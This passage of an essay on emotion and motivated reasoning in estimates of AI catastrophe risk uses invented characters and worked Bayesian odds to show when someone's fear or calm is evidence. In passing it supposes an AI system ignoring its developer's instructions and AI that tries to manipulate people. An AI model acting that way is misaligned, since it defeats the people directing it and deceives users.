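If Priya is afraid mainly because she lost her job, she would be just as afraid if AI were harmless. But if warnings from researchers like Hubinger frightened her, her fear depends partly on the facts, since fewer researchers would presumably give such warnings about a harmless technology. The brother-in-law wants his company to succeed whether or not AI is dangerous. But he works with AI every day and might change his mind if his own system started ignoring his instructions, so his belief may also depend partly on the facts.

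Philosophers call fear *fitting* when its object is dangerous, whether or not the fear is pleasant or useful. A therapist may be right that Priya's fear is ruining her sleep, but that doesn't make it unfitting. Similarly, the brother-in-law's calm may be good for his health and still be a mistake. Fear can also be fitting by luck, as when a man who is afraid of all dogs meets a vicious one.

We can't decide whether fear of AI is fitting without first knowing how dangerous AI is, so neither side can use fittingness to settle how dangerous it is. But it is a mistake to treat fear itself as a malfunction, because someone who felt no fear of a real threat to her family would be responding badly.

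### Whether to become less confident

An irrelevant cause doesn't always count against a belief. Worsnip discusses an example from White, who wouldn't believe that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711 if he hadn't studied philosophy. White's choice of degree has nothing to do with Hume's date of birth, but it gives him no reason to doubt the date.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, describes a more worrying case. In an experiment, you watch a short video and read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients. You leave convinced that the therapy works. Then the experimenters email to say that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that made them find the data compelling, and that they can't tell you which video you saw.

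You should now be less sure. You can't reply that pet therapy does work and so you must have been lucky, because that relies on the judgment the email called into question. Hidden cues could also be influencing the experimenter, but she has no evidence that they are, so she doesn't need to worry. Likewise, telling Priya that she *might* just be scared gives her little reason to change her estimate, but showing her that it doubles whenever she has a bad week would give her a good reason.

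Vavova concludes that people should revise their confidence in a belief, up or down, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Sometimes people can't correct for an influence because they don't know how it affected them.

This is a serious difficulty with AI because people's wishes can bias their estimates in different directions. Priya's wish to matter may raise her estimate while her wish to live lowers it. If she corrects only for the first, she could end up further from the truth. The brother-in-law wants AI to be safe, but he also wants it to change history, and overrating its power could make it seem more dangerous. Debunking can also raise an estimate, since he would have to go above 1% if he became less confident that AI is safe.

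Some philosophers reject this approach because they think the motive makes no difference. In their view, people should keep a convenient belief if the arguments support it and drop it if they don't. Worsnip replies that a biased person can't tell whether the arguments support her belief, because biased reasoning feels the same as following the evidence. This seems right as advice to Priya and the brother-in-law, who have to decide what to think without knowing whether they have weighed the arguments well.

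### What an anxious person's alarm is worth

Dana has to decide how much to learn from Priya's alarm. Suppose she starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks someone like Priya would be alarmed with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't. Priya's alarm should then multiply the odds by

0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33,

which gives odds of about 0.148, or a probability of about 13%. If Priya's temperament completely determined her view, the two probabilities would be equal and the factor would be 1. Her alarm would tell Dana nothing, and Dana should stay at 10%.

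| What Dana observes | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Factor | Dana's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya is alarmed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Priya is calm | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Someone whose temperament decides everything is alarmed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 10% |
| An enthusiast becomes alarmed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 18% |

Priya's alarm would be evidence that AI is *safe* only if the factor were below 1, meaning that she was more likely to panic about a harmless technology than about a deadly one. That is hard to believe, so people who say "she's just anxious, so there's nothing to worry about" are mistaken, even if they are right about her anxiety.

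Learning about Priya's temperament can still lower Dana's estimate if Dana had been trusting her too much. Suppose Dana had thought Priya was hard to frighten, with only a 0.2 chance of being alarmed by a harmless technology. The factor would have been 4, and Dana's estimate would have risen from 10% to about 31%. When she finds out how easily Priya gets frightened, she should lower it to 13%, but no lower.

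A person's conclusion is most informative when it goes against their feelings. If Priya stopped worrying, Dana would learn more from that than from Priya's alarm. Bengio's alarm is informative because it went against his hopes for his work.

Dana also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Ten alarmed campaigners would raise her estimate from 10% to about 66% if she multiplied her odds by 1.33 for each of them, but they have probably read the same articles and frightened one another. If Dana has already studied the arguments that convinced Priya, Priya's alarm may add almost no new evidence.

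### When the argument is on the page

A motive matters most when we have to take someone's word for something. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you disagrees, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But if he pointed out that Kirsten had skipped a page of the score, you could check, and his being Aksel's father wouldn't matter.

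Many arguments about AI can be checked in this way. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, LeCun argues that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that, unlike in ordinary cybersecurity, nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. Even if LeCun were an optimist by temperament and Yampolskiy a worrier, we would still have to ask whether the assistants would work and whether one failure would be fatal.

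Koçak and colleagues also counted the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if another were resolved. For extinction, 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. We can't tell whether LeCun's forecast will come true from knowing why he finds it comforting.

Across all the AI topics studied, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47 on average). This doesn't fit the idea that worried people have feelings instead of reasons. They could still be biased, though, because people can usually find arguments for what they want to believe.

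Motives can also affect what an author leaves out. Priya could write an article that contains only true sentences but mentions no safety method that worked. Readers who know her motive have good reason to look for what's missing, and the same goes for the brother-in-law's pitch to investors. Worsnip therefore denies that it is a fallacy to question people's motives.

### Both sides can make the accusation

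The essay *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* connects extreme fear of AI with paranoia, obsessive thinking and grandiosity, and suggests that worried people project their own anxieties onto technology. It offers no data on people who worry about AI. Ng and Andreessen describe the rewards of acting as a savior, while campaigners such as PauseAI say that people who aren't worried are in denial.

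Safety researchers have pointed out other biases that could mislead AI developers, who may overestimate their control over a system, grow fond of it through long exposure, or stick with a flawed design because they have already put so much work into it. These tendencies are real in other settings, but that doesn't show how strongly they affect developers. Campaigners could have some of them too. Priya may overestimate her influence over governments, and after two years of campaigning she has invested a lot in being right.

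Suppose the brother-in-law would be calm with probability 0.8 if AI were safe and 0.6 if it were dangerous, the reverse of Priya's probabilities for alarm. His calm multiplies Dana's odds by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which cancels the effect of Priya's alarm and returns Dana to 10%. To get any other result, she needs evidence that one of them is more swayed by emotion, or knows more, than the other.

Ballantyne objects to inferring an opponent's bias from the disagreement itself, which he calls dogmatic dismissal, because anyone could do this to any opponent and never change their mind. The brother-in-law would be doing it if he reasoned that he is right, that Priya is intelligent and has read the same papers, and that she must therefore be biased. A better case for bias would show that something tends to distort judgments of this kind, that it applies to Priya, and that nothing we know about her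 offsets it. If Aksel's father were a trained contest judge, for instance, being a father might not distort his judgment. Ballantyne thinks dismissing opponents as biased is justified less often than people would like.

There is also a moral objection to psychologizing. Flowerree argues in *When to Psychologize?* that dismissing someone's sincere reasons risks wronging her, and that we should psychologize only when we can know that she is in bad faith. Shields (2026) thinks we should psychologize people in powerful formal positions by default and be more hesitant with others. On that view, the head of an AI company is a fairer target than Priya. Following these rules may be considerate, but it doesn't show whose estimate is more accurate.

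### Checking oneself

Readers can check their own estimates by asking which conclusion would bring relief, then looking harder at the arguments for it. But almost everyone would be relieved to learn that AI is safe, so it also helps to ask which conclusion would be embarrassing to admit to friends or investors.

Another check is to imagine that the evidence had pointed the other way. If the brother-in-law is impressed when an AI system passes a safety test, he can ask himself whether he would have taken a failure as seriously or complained that the test was unrealistic.

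It is also suspicious when every consideration favors the same side. Worsnip notes that people find trade-offs uncomfortable and tend to believe whatever makes them disappear. Someone who thinks AI is both deadly and useless could be right, as could someone who thinks it will cure cancer and can't possibly go wrong, but neither has to weigh benefits against risks.

People usually can't detect their own motivated reasoning, which weakens any check that relies on introspection. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (2024) examines critics' empirical argument that reflection is too unreliable to deserve much trust. It responds partly by distinguishing between reflecting alone and reflecting with someone who disagrees. Priya might therefore learn more from talking with the brother-in-law than from reflecting alone.

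Instead of relying on introspection, Dana could also write down her estimate every Sunday for three months, along with how she had slept and whether she had quarrelled with anyone. She might find that her estimate averaged 8% after good weeks and 15% after bad ones. That would be a reason to distrust the 15%, though it wouldn't prove that 8% was right. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that even when an irrelevant influence isn't enough to make someone give up a belief, it can give them a reason to do something about the worry.

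There is little evidence that such checks work. People seem to rely less on a passing emotion when they become aware of how they are judging, but paying them to be accurate did little to reduce wishful guesses about cards. No experiment seems to have tried any of these checks on beliefs about AI. Researchers could add one to an experiment that induces fear before asking for people's p(doom). Half of the frightened group and half of the calm group, chosen at random, would answer the question about relief before giving their p(doom). If the check works, the frightened and calm groups' estimates should differ less among the people who answered that question.
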